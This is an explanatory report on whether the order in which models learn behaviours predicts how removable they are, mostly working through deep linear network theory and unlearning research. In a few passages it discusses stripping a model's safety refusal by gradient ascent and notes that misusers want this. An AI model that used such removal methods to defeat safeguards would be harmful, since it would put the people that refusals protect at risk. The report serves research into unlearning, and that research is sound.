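# Does the order in which models acquire behaviours predict how removable they are?

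## What acquisition order and removal mean

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text, and it acquires its behaviours in sequence. Some appear early because the training procedure produces them sooner, and others appear late because developers teach them in a later step. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) gives the usual reasons someone may want to remove a behaviour after training: copyrighted text, sensitive or harmful knowledge, and unwanted words or phrases. It would be useful to know whether the order of learning predicts how hard a behaviour is to remove, because developers can easily record that order and can partly choose it. If the order reliably predicted this, they could teach risky material when it would be easiest to remove and safety habits when they would be hardest to remove.

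A model might learn grammar first, then facts, then a stock refusal of dangerous requests, such as "Sorry, I can not assist you". This order is realistic. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, tracked 91 small tasks through the training of several open models and found that the models learned copying and changes of word form before tasks that need knowledge, such as translation. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, taught models this kind of refusal after their general training. Someone who finds private details among the model's facts wants to remove them, while someone who intends to misuse the model wants to remove the refusal. Hardly anyone wants to remove the grammar, but removing the facts or the refusal clumsily may damage it.

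### How training works

A network's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers (billions of them in a large model) that set how strongly each unit influences the next. Training starts from random weights and repeats one step many times. The network makes predictions for a batch of examples, and a formula called the loss measures how wrong they are. The training program then computes the gradient of the loss, uses it to find the small change to the weights that would lower the loss fastest, and adjusts the weights in that direction. This is called gradient descent, and the learning rate sets the size of each adjustment. The procedure doesn't specify which behaviours the network learns or when.

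The finished weights also don't show when a model acquired an ability. To find that out, researchers need checkpoints, which are copies of the weights that developers save during training. Liu and colleagues had about twenty per model, from up to the first trillion tokens of training (a token is a word or a piece of one). Two skills that appeared between the same two neighbouring checkpoints therefore count as simultaneous.

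Developers usually train a model in at least two parts. Pretraining is the long first run on a very large body of general text. Fine-tuning is a shorter, later run on narrower data, such as sample conversations, worked mathematics or refusals. The distinction between them has become less clear. Elgaar and Amiri (2026) point out in *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* that the developers of Llama 3 changed the mix of text during pretraining, and that OLMo 2 went through two stages and Olmo 3 went through three before fine-tuning began.

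The most exact theory of learning order uses the singular value decomposition, a tool from linear algebra that splits a table of numbers into simple patterns and ranks them by size. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) illustrates it with a table that has one column each for a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose, and one row for each property (moves, flies, swims, has bark, has petals). One large pattern pairs a split between the animal and plant columns with a split between the rows, in which moving goes with the animals. Smaller patterns separate the canary from the salmon and the oak from the rose. Multiplying each pattern by its size and adding the results gives back the original table.

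The size of a pattern is its singular value, and the paired lists of columns and rows are its singular vectors. In a linear network, where the output is the input multiplied by successive tables of weights, each pattern is one mode of what the network learns. The mode strength is how much of that pattern the network has learned so far. It grows from near zero to the singular value, and under suitable conditions larger modes reach their full values sooner. "Learned earlier" therefore has a precise meaning in a linear network, but researchers have to choose a definition for grammar or refusals in a language model.

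### Two kinds of order

Acquisition order is the order in which behaviours appear as a model trains on a fixed mix of data. Nobody sets it directly. Liu and colleagues measure it by emergence time, the first checkpoint at which a model's accuracy on a task passes a threshold. The order was similar across their models when the threshold was a fixed accuracy, but much less so when it was a share of each model's own best score.

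Research on image classifiers measures when a network learns single pictures instead of tasks. Hacohen and Tuytelaars (2024), in *Forgetting Order of Continual Learning*, score a picture by the share of epochs (full passes through the data) after which the network labels it correctly. Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2020), in *When Do Curricula Work?*, record the epoch from which the label stays correct. The two measures can disagree sharply. Suppose that in a run of 100 epochs, a network gets a picture right from epoch 5, loses it at epoch 90 and regains it at epoch 95. The network labelled the picture correctly after 91 of the 100 epochs, so the first measure counts it as learned quickly, while the second dates it to epoch 95.

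Stage order is the order in which developers present different datasets or objectives to a model. Yu and colleagues deliberately varied it when fine-tuning each base model on four datasets: general instructions, facts about fictitious authors, school mathematics, and refusals. They placed the refusals first, second, third or fourth and kept the other three datasets in the same relative order. This produced four versions of each base model, trained on the same data in different orders.

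In the example of grammar, facts and refusal, "grammar before facts" describes acquisition order, because the model learns both from the same pretraining text. The refusal comes after the facts because a developer decided it would, so that is stage order.

Evidence about the order in which behaviours emerge need not apply to the order in which developers present training data, mainly because later training rehearses some behaviours more than others. Every sentence in pretraining reinforces the grammar a model picked up early, whereas the data of an early fine-tuning stage stop when that stage ends. *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples* (Jagielski, Thakkar and colleagues, 2022) counts forgetting from the step at which training last used an example. By that measure, grammar is recent at the end of pretraining however early it emerged, while the contents of an early fine-tuning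 stage are old. It could easily be true both that models keep what they acquired early and that they lose what developers showed them early.

Acquisition order and stage order also differ in what they can show about causes. Acquisition order depends at least partly on the behaviours themselves, including how common they are in the data, how simple they are, and how much they build on one another. An early behaviour may therefore resist removal because it is common rather than because it was learned early. An experimenter can assign stage order and use the same refusals in every position, so a difference in outcome must come from the position and any training that followed.

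Changing the order in which a model sees its training data does not reliably change the order in which it learns. In one image experiment, Wu and colleagues found that the learning order stayed about the same when easy pictures came first or pictures were added in random order, and clearly changed only when hard pictures came first. Elgaar and Amiri sorted pretraining text by simple linguistic scores and found the same sequence of training phases as with the same text shuffled, but the time spent in each phase differed. They identified these phases from statistics of the weights, so the result gives little direct evidence about skills.

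### Forget sets, retain sets and four measures of removability

Passive forgetting occurs when a model unintentionally loses a behaviour as training continues on other data. Unlearning is deliberate, and it starts by dividing the training data into a forget set, whose influence should be removed, and a retain set, whose influence should remain. The usual ideal, as Yu and colleagues describe it, is a model that behaves as if it had been trained from scratch on the retain set alone. Retraining a large model for every unlearning request costs far too much, so practical methods adjust the existing model's weights.

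Separating the forget set from the retain set is harder than it sounds. For the refusal, the forget set is simply the refusal dataset. For facts, Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, define one topic, the Challenger space shuttle disaster, by 25 facts and then need many differently worded questions to check that each has gone. Nobody can list the full retain set, since it covers everything else the model knows, and they argue that the retain examples a developer chooses determine what the model will in effect forget. A forget set for grammar is hardly possible, because nearly every document contains grammar. Comparisons of removability across the acquisition order therefore tend to leave out the behaviours acquired earliest.

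When researchers ask how removable a behaviour is, they measure at least four different things.

The speed of passive forgetting is measured by the number of further training steps, on data without the behaviour, before the behaviour disappears. Definitions of "disappears" vary. Hacohen and Tuytelaars count a picture as remembered if the network labels it correctly at the end of the first task and again at the end of the next. Jagielski and colleagues use a test from privacy research. They count an example as forgotten if, *k* steps after its last use, an attacker trying to detect that it was in the training data has a success rate of at most *α*, a chosen threshold. For a yes-or-no guess, an *α* of 50 per cent means the attacker does no better than chance. A network can fail the accuracy test and still hold detectable traces of the example. The speed also depends on the new data. Keeping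 some pretraining data in the fine-tuning mix greatly reduces forgetting, according to *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026).

The natural measure for deliberate unlearning is the number of steps it takes. The basic method is gradient ascent, in which each step changes the weights to raise the loss on the forget set. Yu and colleagues instead fix the amount of unlearning and measure how far the log-probability of the refusal and twenty rephrasings of it has fallen. Both measures depend on the algorithm and the learning rate, so they are useful only for comparing models that were treated identically.

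Collateral damage is the loss of wanted abilities. It should be compared at equal levels of forgetting, since a removal attempt can avoid damage by removing nothing. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) compares models by how much loss on retained text has risen when loss on the forget text has risen by 0.4. The damage can affect unexpected abilities. When Peleg and colleagues used an older set of training questions to make a model unlearn the Challenger disaster, five of the six methods they tried left the model unable to identify which letter in the word "Challenger" is the first to appear twice.

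A removal is durable if it resists relearning, meaning that further training on related data does not quickly undo it. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give the strictest standard, which is that the weights left after unlearning should contain no information about the removed fact. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949 instead, the weights after a true removal should be the same, apart from chance variation. In symbols, I(U(θ), Y) = 0, where Y is the answer, θ the trained weights, U the unlearning procedure, and I the mutual information, which measures how much can be learned about one quantity from another.

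Measuring that quantity directly in a large model is impractical, so they approximate it. They split the forget facts into two groups, chosen so that knowing one group doesn't help in guessing the other. They unlearn both, retrain the model on one group and test it on the other. Retraining could not have taught the model the facts in the tested group, so any that return were still in the weights after unlearning. The score is the unlearned model's accuracy on the tested group after this retraining, divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. If the original reaches 80 per cent and the unlearned model 40, half of the knowledge was hidden and recoverable.

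The 2026 survey *Unlearning in LLMs* sorts evaluations into forgetting effectiveness, knowledge retention and robustness. These categories roughly match the three measures that apply to deliberate removal. Passive forgetting has its own literature, and people who cite results from one literature in the other often switch measures without noticing.

An invented case shows how much that matters. A developer takes the model with the stock refusal and trains it for another 10,000 steps on cookery recipes. It still refuses 95 dangerous requests in 100. Someone else then runs gradient ascent on the refusals, and after 30 steps the model refuses only 2 in 100, while its mathematics score has dropped by one point. Ten sample refusals bring the rate back to 90. The behaviour is hard to remove if we measure passive forgetting, but easy if we measure unlearning steps or collateral damage. If we measure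 durability, nobody removed it at all. Measures of forgetting can also disagree in real models. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (Luo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that small models stopped producing certain constructions of an artificial grammar long before they lost the ability to interpret them.

### Three rival predictions

*Last in, first out* is the hypothesis that a model first loses what it learned most recently. Hacohen and Tuytelaars drew it from image classifiers trained on one task and then another, which tended to remember the pictures they had learned quickly in the first task. For the model with the stock refusal, the hypothesis implies that further training would remove the refusal first, then the facts, and the grammar last, if at all. The evidence concerns passive forgetting and acquisition order within one task, so applying the hypothesis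 to a refusal that developers added in a separate stage is an extrapolation.

*The newest is hardest to remove* is a claim about how the order of training stages affects the number of unlearning steps. Yu and colleagues report that gradient-based unlearning was usually slowest when the refusal stage came last, immediately before the unlearning, and they call this the recency effect. If this holds generally, gradient ascent will remove a refusal more slowly when developers teach it last than when they teach it before some other stage. This conflicts with last in, first out only if someone states either as a general law, because a behaviour might fade quickly under unrelated training and still respond slowly to gradient ascent.

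The sceptical prediction is that *order predicts nothing once frequency and overlap with other skills are held fixed*. It draws on findings, cited in *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning* (2026), that unlearning difficulty depends on how entangled the forget data are with the retained data and how strongly the model has memorised them. Wybitul and colleagues deliberately varied the entanglement and found that more of it led to more collateral damage. A sceptic would say that grammar is both learned early and hard to remove because it occurs everywhere and every other skill uses it.

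Testing this requires pairs of behaviours that match in frequency and overlap but differ in when the model learned them. Such pairs are scarce for acquisition order, since frequency and overlap probably strongly influence that order. For stage order, frequency is already matched, because Yu and colleagues moved the same dataset between positions. Overlap is less certain, because the stages after refusal training may alter the internal features that refusals share with other skills. A recency effect in that design counts against the sceptic's view unless someone can show that overlap changed along with position.

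## How deep linear networks learn one component at a time

Nobody can yet calculate from a language model's training data when a given skill will appear. Researchers can do this for deep linear networks, at least under some conditions, and the calculation also shows what determines the order of learning. Most networks apply a nonlinear step between one weight matrix and the next, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. A deep linear network has no such step, so a single matrix equal to the product of its weight matrices would give the same output for every input. With two layers, the output for an input x is W₂W₁x, and the single matrix is W₂W₁.

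The extra layers therefore add nothing to what the network can represent, but they change how it learns. Because the layers are multiplied together, the effect of adjusting a weight in one layer depends on the weights in the other. Both layers keep changing, so the speed of learning changes too. In *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013), Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli worked out the whole course of training for a special class of starting weights. Saxe and colleagues later used the result to explain why a network separates animals from plants before it separates canaries from salmon. According to *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* (2026), Fukumizu had already published part of the mathematics, an exact solution for balanced starting weights (defined below), in 1998.

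### The equation for one mode

The smallest example has one input, one output and two layers with one weight each, w₁ and w₂. The network multiplies its input by a = w₁w₂, and it should learn to multiply by s. Here a is the mode strength and s is the singular value. The loss is ½(s − a)².

If the learning rate is small, we can treat training as continuous in time. One unit of time is then one divided by the learning rate, or 1,000 steps at a rate of 0.001. Gradient descent changes the two weights at these speeds:

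dw₁/dt = w₂(s − a)

dw₂/dt = w₁(s − a)

Each weight's speed is the remaining error multiplied by the *other* weight. If w₂ is close to zero, w₁ hardly moves even when the error is large, which is why training from small weights starts slowly.

Multiplying the first equation by w₁ and the second by w₂ makes the right-hand sides identical, so the difference w₁² − w₂² never changes during training. Weights that start out equal stay equal, and researchers call such weights balanced. Small random weights are nearly balanced, since both squares are close to zero. With w₁ = w₂, each square equals a, and the product rule gives

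da/dt = w₂(dw₁/dt) + w₁(dw₂/dt) = (w₂² + w₁²)(s − a) = 2a(s − a).

This is the logistic equation, which biologists use for a population with limited food. Growth is slow at first because there is little to grow from, and slow at the end because there is little room left. Starting from a strength of a₀, the solution is

a(t) = s / (1 + ((s − a₀)/a₀) · e^(−2st)).

The curve is S-shaped. Setting a(t) to s/2 gives the time at which the mode reaches half its final strength:

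t = (1/2s) · ln((s − a₀)/a₀).

The singular value appears twice, but the logarithm barely responds to it when a₀ is tiny. Doubling s therefore roughly halves the time.

Saxe and colleagues needed two conditions for each of the many modes in a larger network to follow this equation independently. The inputs must be whitened, so that their components are uncorrelated and have equal variance. The starting weights must also line up with the modes, so that each mode has its own direction among the hidden units (the numbers between the two layers). Otherwise, one mode's input pattern partly triggers another's output pattern, which adds to the loss, so training gradually separates the modes.

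The formula was still a good approximation to the growth of the modes in a simulation that did not meet the second condition. The simulated linear network learned 1,000 properties for each of 32 items, starting from small random weights that were not aligned with the modes.

### Three modes and the steps in the loss

Suppose a network has three modes with singular values 4, 2 and 1, each starting at a strength of 0.001. They reach half their final strength after about 1.04, 1.90 and 3.45 time units. The loss is the sum of ½(s − a)² over the three modes, where s is a mode's singular value and a is its current strength.

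| Time | Strength of mode 4 | Strength of mode 2 | Strength of mode 1 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 10.49 |
| 1.0 | 1.71 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 5.01 |
| 1.5 | 3.90 | 0.34 | 0.02 | 1.87 |
| 2.5 | 4.00 | 1.83 | 0.13 | 0.39 |
| 3.5 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 0.52 | 0.11 |
| 5.0 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 0.96 | 0.00 |

Learning the first mode lowers the loss by 8, the second by 2 and the third by 0.5. With this starting strength, the second mode is already growing noticeably when the first one finishes, so the drops overlap instead of forming separate steps with levels at about 10.5, 2.5, 0.5 and 0.

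A smaller starting value separates the modes in time. If a₀ is one billionth, the half-strength times become 2.76, 5.35 and 10.36. Each rise starts later but takes no longer than before. Going from 10 to 90 per cent of full strength still takes (ln 9)/s, which is 0.55, 1.10 and 2.20 time units for the three modes. At time 4 the loss is 2.48, almost exactly what we would expect if the network had learned only the first mode.

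This order comes from depth. In a network with a single table of weights, the strength b of a mode with singular value s follows db/dt = s − b, without the extra factor that slows down small weights. Starting from zero, every mode reaches half its final strength at time ln 2, or about 0.69, whatever the value of s. Saxe and colleagues conclude that such a network learns essentially all its modes at the same time.

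Adding layers beyond the second spreads the modes' learning times further apart. For L balanced layers the equation becomes da/dt = L · a^(2 − 2/L) · (s − a), which reduces to the equation above when L = 2. With three layers and the same starting strength of 0.001, the three modes reach half strength at times of about 2.4, 4.7 and 9.1.

Even in a network this simple, one behaviour can depend on several modes. The network's answer to a question such as "can a salmon fly?" is the sum of their contributions. In the example with the canary, the salmon, the oak and the rose, Saxe and colleagues found that the predicted value for a flying salmon first rose during training and then fell. The first two modes to develop pushed it up, because they treat the salmon much like the canary, and the later mode that separates birds from fish pushed it back down. So the network may not learn a fact about salmon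 at any single time, even though it learns each mode at a definite time.

### Moving from saddle to saddle

The levels of the staircase correspond to saddles. When the weights of all three modes are zero, the gradient is zero too, because each weight's speed is proportional to the other weight in its mode. But this point is not a minimum, because slightly increasing both weights of any mode would lower the loss. According to *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025), every point with zero gradient in a deep linear network trained on squared error is either a best possible solution or a saddle, so there are no poor local minima.

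In the example, the gradient is zero whenever every mode is either absent or complete. Seven of these eight combinations are saddles, and the eighth, with all three modes complete, is the solution. If training starts from very small, equal strengths, it passes close to only three saddles before reaching the solution: the one with no modes, the one with only the strongest mode, and the one with the two strongest.

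Near a saddle the loss is almost flat, but the missing modes are still growing. While a is far below s, the equation is approximately da/dt = 2sa, so each missing mode grows exponentially at a rate of 2s. The loss stays almost flat until one of them becomes large enough to reduce it noticeably. That mode then rises quickly to its full value, and the network arrives near the next saddle.

The rank of a table is the number of independent patterns needed to build it. The modes rise one after another, and each raises the effective rank of the network's input-output table by one, which is why researchers call this incremental rank learning. If two singular values are equal, their modes rise together and the rank goes up by two.

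All of this assumes the starting weights line up with the modes. In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks*, Jacot, Ged and colleagues (2021) dropped that assumption and drew the starting weights at random. They kept the size of the network fixed and studied what happens as the starting weights shrink towards zero. They also allowed any smooth convex measure of error, not just the squared error.

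The proof covers the first step, in which the network leaves the saddle at zero after a long time nearby and approaches a saddle of rank one. Along this path, it behaves as if it had only one unit in each hidden layer. The proof requires the gradient at zero to have a single strongest direction. The result holds with probability 1 for networks with up to three layers of weights. For deeper networks, the proof guarantees only a probability of at least one half, because it doesn't rule out training getting stuck.

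They conjecture the remaining steps, in which training continues through saddles of rising rank, as if it were a search for the best solution of rank one, then of rank two, and so on until the fit is good enough. In one experiment, a four-layer network had to reconstruct a ten-by-ten matrix of rank three from some of its entries, and its loss plateaued three times.

Two obstacles prevented a full proof. First, random starting weights make it very unlikely that training leaves the first saddle in a bad direction, but training itself determines how the network approaches the second saddle, and the proof doesn't rule out a bad approach there. Jacot and colleagues suggest that a little random noise near each saddle could solve this. Second, in networks with more than two layers, the loss has a more complicated shape around the second saddle than around zero. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron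 Pursuit* (2025) still listed saddle-to-saddle behaviour throughout training, especially in deeper networks, as an open problem.

For two-layer networks, the whole sequence has been proved under narrower conditions. Martin, Bach and Biroli (2026) restate the result in *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* and credit it to several earlier papers. They assume whitened inputs, set one layer to zero at the start, and give the other a small random set of perpendicular directions. Let ρ be the square of the size of the starting weights. In the limit of small ρ, at time r · ln(1/ρ) the network has fully learned every mode with a singular value above 1/(2r) and has learned none of the others. Modes with singular values 4, 2 and 1 are therefore learned at r = 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2. A network with m hidden units can learn only the m strongest modes, so the sequence stops early if the hidden layer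 has too few units.

### Directions settle before strengths grow

Random starting weights lead to nearly the same result as weights that start out lined up with the modes, because the random weights line up early in training. While they are tiny, the network's output is negligible and the error hardly changes, so every training step stretches the weights in almost the same way, most of all along the strongest mode.

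In the example with a starting strength of one billionth, the modes with singular values 4 and 2 begin equal. After one time unit, the first has grown by a factor of e⁸ and the second by e⁴, so the first is about 55 times as large. This lead nearly determines which pattern the network will learn first, even though the network's outputs have barely changed. The first mode's strength is still only about three millionths, and the loss has fallen by roughly one part in a million.

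Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021), in *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners*, called this silent alignment. They described it using the tangent kernel, which measures how much a training step on one example changes the output for another. Early in training, while this kernel is still small, it takes on its final structure, and afterwards it mainly grows in size. They observed the effect with small starting weights and whitened data, and found that unwhitened data can weaken it.

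Martin and colleagues (2026) extend the analysis to very large networks, in which the numbers of inputs, hidden units and outputs all grow in proportion. Earlier work on this case assumed that the weights lined up with the data from the start. Martin and colleagues instead start the weights in random directions and derive the distribution of mode strengths at every time. Alignment takes a fixed time, however small the starting weights are, while the visible learning happens on a timescale that grows with ln(1/ρ).

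Their result also limits what "one at a time" can mean. In a large network, the singular values may lie so close together that the separate steps merge. The network still learns stronger modes before weaker ones, but the boundary between learned and unlearned modes moves smoothly, and the loss falls without plateaus. Close singular values also make the directions slower to separate. The error in separating two groups of modes shrinks exponentially with time if there is a clear gap between their singular values, but without a gap the best general guarantee is that it shrinks in proportion to 1/t. A smooth loss curve is therefore no evidence against ordered learning, although the order of two neighbouring modes may mean very little.

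These results describe a limit that takes extreme settings to approach. To compare the moving boundary with simulations, Martin and colleagues used 500 inputs and set ρ to 10⁻⁴⁰, far smaller than anyone would choose for a practical network. The method also requires two layers and whitened inputs. They expect early alignment to survive without whitening, because the terms involving correlations between inputs are negligible while the weights are tiny. But they warn that with correlated inputs, the later order of learning may depend on the path training takes rather than on a single list of singular values fixed in advance.

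Because of silent alignment, emergence time in a linear network would mark the rise in a component's strength but miss the earlier period in which its direction formed. If the same happens in language models, a skill starts developing before its emergence time, possibly long before.

### Learning from small batches

The equations so far assume that every step uses the gradient over all the data. In practice, developers use stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples. The estimate is noisy, and the noise could in principle change the order in which the network learns the components.

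Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, found that the noise from training on small batches doesn't change the order in which the network learns its modes. They modelled this noise by adding to each mode's equation a random term whose size depends on the current weights. In their experiments with a six-layer network and five modes, the network learned the modes from strongest to weakest with both full gradients and small batches, but more slowly with small batches.

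They also calculated how the noise along a mode changes as the mode grows. When the training labels have no errors, the noise is proportional to (s − a)² · a^(4 − 4/L), so it is small when the mode has barely begun to grow and vanishes when the mode is complete. It peaks when the mode reaches half of its full strength in a two-layer network and 60 per cent in a four-layer one. A rise and fall in the noise along a direction could therefore show that the network is in the middle of learning it. If the labels contain random errors, the noise no longer vanishes at the end, and it has no peak for modes that are weak compared with those errors.

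To get separate equations for the modes, Corlouer and colleagues had to assume that the weights stay balanced and aligned throughout training, that the inputs are whitened, and that every batch contains fresh examples. Their experiments relaxed the first two assumptions and still showed the predicted pattern. Their continuous model seems to predict the order of learning reliably, but not how long learning takes. In one comparison, stochastic gradient descent took about 200 time units to learn all the modes, while a simulation of the model took about 30.

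### When a weak mode comes first

Strong modes are learned first only if all modes start at similar strengths. If the mode with singular value 1 starts at 0.1 instead of 0.001, it reaches half strength at time 1.10 or so, well before the mode with singular value 2 and at almost the same time as the strongest mode.

An earlier training stage can create this kind of head start. Saxe and colleagues studied a linear network that first learned to reproduce its own inputs and then learned a task. When the main patterns of variation in the inputs matched the input patterns the task used, the first stage left the relevant modes with large starting strengths, and the second stage went faster. They tested this with five-layer networks on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The pretrained network learned faster than one that started from small random weights, even counting pretraining time.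 The order of training stages can therefore affect the order in which a network learns modes in a later stage, because the earlier stage sets each mode's starting strength.

A linear network with at least two layers learns components in order of their singular values, largest first, if its inputs are whitened and all components start equally small. A component's singular value measures how much of the training data it accounts for, so components that many examples share tend to be learned first. This makes it hard to use linear networks to rebut the claim that order predicts nothing once frequency is held fixed, because the singular value determines both how much a component explains and when the network learns it. The theory also doesn't yet cover removal. Its equations describe how components grow towards their singular values under a fixed training objective, and removing a component requires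 a different objective.

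## Removing a learned component from a linear network

Suppose a two-layer linear network has learned three modes with singular values 4, 2 and 1, in that order, and someone wants to remove one. They can delete it from the weights, apply weight decay, retrain it towards zero or run gradient ascent. Small changes to the single-mode learning equation give the result in each case. The table covers every method except deletion, which takes no training time. As before, each mode starts training at strength 0.001.

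| | Mode 4 | Mode 2 | Mode 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original learning: time to half strength | 1.04 | 1.90 | 3.45 |
| Weight decay: setting at which the mode vanishes | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Retraining towards zero: time to fall to 0.1 | 4.88 | 4.75 | 4.50 |
| Relearning: time from 0.1 back to half strength | 0.46 | 0.74 | 1.10 |
| Gradient ascent after 5 units of training: time to half strength | 3.96 | 3.10 | 1.55 |
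| Gradient ascent when every mode is 0.01 short of full strength: time to half strength | 0.75 | 1.32 | 2.30 |

The mode learned last is removed first under weight decay and in the first of the two ascent rows, but last in the second ascent row. Under retraining, the order of learning hardly matters.

### Deleting a mode from the weights

The network's input-output table is a sum of three modes, so anyone who can compute its singular value decomposition can subtract one mode and leave the other two unchanged. This works equally well for each mode, regardless of the order in which the network learned them.

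Whether the deletion lasts depends on how the editor makes it. A mode's strength is the product of two weights, so setting either weight to zero removes the mode from the network's outputs. After training, both weights of the strongest mode equal 2. If the editor sets only w₁ to zero and leaves w₂ at 2, further training on the original data raises w₁ at an initial speed of w₂(s − a) = 8. The mode returns to half strength in 0.15 time units. The weakest mode takes 0.60 units, compared with 3.45 when the network first learned it.

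If the editor sets both weights to zero, the gradient for that mode is zero because the network is at a saddle. The mode would never return in exact arithmetic, but in practice a little noise would start it growing again from almost nothing, so relearning would be at least as slow as the original learning. The two edits produce identical outputs, but only the second meets Deeb and Roger's standard that the weights should hold no information about what was removed.

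### Weight decay

Weight decay is a common addition to training that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. It amounts to adding (λ/2)(w₁² + w₂²) to the loss, where λ sets how strong the decay is. Each weight's equation gains a term −λw, and for balanced weights the mode strength follows

da/dt = 2a(s − a) − 2λa = 2a((s − λ) − a).

This is the learning equation with s − λ in place of s. A mode settles at strength s − λ if that is positive, and otherwise fades to 0. With λ = 1.5, the three modes end at 2.5, 0.5 and 0. More generally, a penalty on the squared weights of a two-layer linear network acts as a penalty on the sum of the singular values (Wang and Jacot, 2023, *Implicit bias of SGD in L2-regularized linear DNNs*).

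As the weight decay strength λ rises, the modes vanish in the reverse of the order in which the network learned them. Their singular values cause this, not the time of learning. The network can learn the mode with singular value 1 before the mode with singular value 2 if the weaker mode has a head start. But each mode's final strength under weight decay is still its singular value s minus λ, so the weaker mode still vanishes first. This agrees with the sceptical view that order predicts nothing once other properties are held fixed.

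Weight decay also shrinks the modes it doesn't remove. Setting λ = 1 removes the weakest mode but cuts the other two to 3 and 1, raising the loss to 1.5. Deleting only the weakest mode raises the loss to 0.5. Weight decay cannot remove the strongest mode without removing all three.

The rule changes in deeper networks. Ziyin et al. (2022), in *Exact Solutions of a Deep Linear Network*, found that weight decay can create bad minima at zero when a network has more than one hidden layer. For example, a mode with singular value s and three balanced layers of weights can hold a steady strength a above zero only if a^(1/3) · (s − a) = λ, where λ is the weight decay. The left-hand side is largest when a = s/4, and the mode collapses once λ exceeds that maximum. For singular values 1, 2 and 4, this happens at λ of about 0.47, 1.19 and 3, so the weakest mode still collapses first as λ increases.

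But the collapse is sudden, and lowering λ does not undo it. The strongest mode falls from a strength of 1 to zero. Near zero, the force from the training data is proportional to the square of the weight, while the decay is proportional to the weight, so the decay is stronger for any λ above zero. In a two-layer network both are proportional to the weight, so the mode grows back once λ drops below s.

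Wang and Jacot proved a more general one-way result for networks with at least three layers of weights. The networks learned to fill in the missing entries of a table by training with weight decay on one randomly chosen known entry at a time. The loss can have several local minima with different ranks. Training has some chance of jumping from a higher-rank minimum to a lower-rank one, but it can't jump back. For each rank *r*, the proof defines a region around the minima of rank *r* or less. If the weight decay and learning rate are small enough, training can't leave this region once inside, and it eventually enters the region if *r* is at least 1.

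The network can enter the low-rank region by chance, if the random draws come from only *r* columns of the table for long enough that the weights serving the other columns decay almost to nothing. It can't leave, because the data have very little effect on a direction whose singular value is nearly zero, and weight decay keeps that value near zero.

In one experiment, Wang and Jacot gave networks three entries of a two-by-two table (1, 0.25 and 1), and the networks had to fill in the fourth, which is 4 if the table has rank one. A three-layer network with strong weight decay and a high learning rate jumped to rank one at around step 2,000. They also copied this network at different times during training and finished training the copies with gentler settings. Only the copies made after the jump got the missing entry right. When they replaced 0.25 with 0.1, none of five three-layer networks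 jumped in the first 5,000 steps, while all five four-layer networks did.

These jumps lower the rank, whereas Jacot and colleagues expect it to rise one saddle at a time when a network learns from small weights. The theorem covers only the number of components, not which one disappears. Decay at small singular values favours losing the weakest component, which the network usually learned last, but the chance event that starts a jump depends on which columns the draws miss. Wang and Jacot warn that the average wait for a jump can be "absurdly large". Their proof that jumps occur also assumes independent draws, whereas developers usually shuffle the data and use each example once per epoch.

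### Retraining towards zero

Another way to remove a mode is to keep training on the same inputs with new targets that no longer contain it. The target strength is then zero, and the learning equation becomes

da/dt = 2a(0 − a) = −2a².

The singular value s now matters only as the mode's starting strength. A mode takes time ½(1/r − 1/s) to fall from s to a residue r. For a residue of 0.1, the first term contributes 5 time units and the second subtracts at most 0.5. The last mode learned reaches that residue slightly sooner because it starts weaker.

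The last traces of a mode take by far the longest to remove. The strongest mode falls from 4 to 2 in an eighth of a time unit, but going from 0.1 to 0.05 takes 5 units. Removal slows because both weights shrink, and how fast each one changes depends on the size of the other. Returning the mode to its starting strength of 0.001 would take about 500 units, although the network learned it in only a few.

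If retraining stops earlier, some of each mode remains, and relearning starts from there. Starting from a strength of 0.1, all three modes return to half strength in less than half their original learning time, according to the formula from Saxe and colleagues. At 0.1, the strongest mode produces only 2.5 per cent of its former output and might seem to be gone, but it returns to half strength in 0.46 units of time. If we measure durability by relearning time, the mode learned first is the hardest to remove, even though retraining suppressed it about as quickly as the others.

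The same equation describes passive forgetting when the new data contain the old inputs without the old association. If the new data never include the mode's input pattern, the mode's gradient is zero and the network doesn't forget it.

Braun, Dominé and colleagues, in *Exact learning dynamics of deep linear networks with prior knowledge*, solved the learning dynamics of a two-layer linear network that learns a sequence of tasks with whitened inputs and balanced weights. Once the network has fully learned a new task, its input-output table keeps nothing from its earlier state. The loss on an old task is then half the sum of the squared differences between the two tasks' tables, plus a constant. For example, if the new task matches the old one except that it lacks a mode with singular value 2, the loss on the old task rises by ½ · 2² = 2, regardless of when the network learned that mode. The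 formula matched simulations of 50 linear networks. Nonlinear networks typically forgot more, and the formula did not predict how much.

### Gradient ascent and the remaining gap

Gradient ascent on the full loss reverses the sign of every step, so the equation for a mode becomes

da/dt = −2a(s − a).

Gradient ascent runs the learning equation backwards in time. If training lasted 5 units, 1 unit of ascent returns the network to its state at time 4. The weakest mode reached half strength at time 3.45, so it falls to half strength again after 1.55 units of ascent. The strongest mode takes 3.96 units. Within a single training run, ascent therefore removes the most recently learned mode first.

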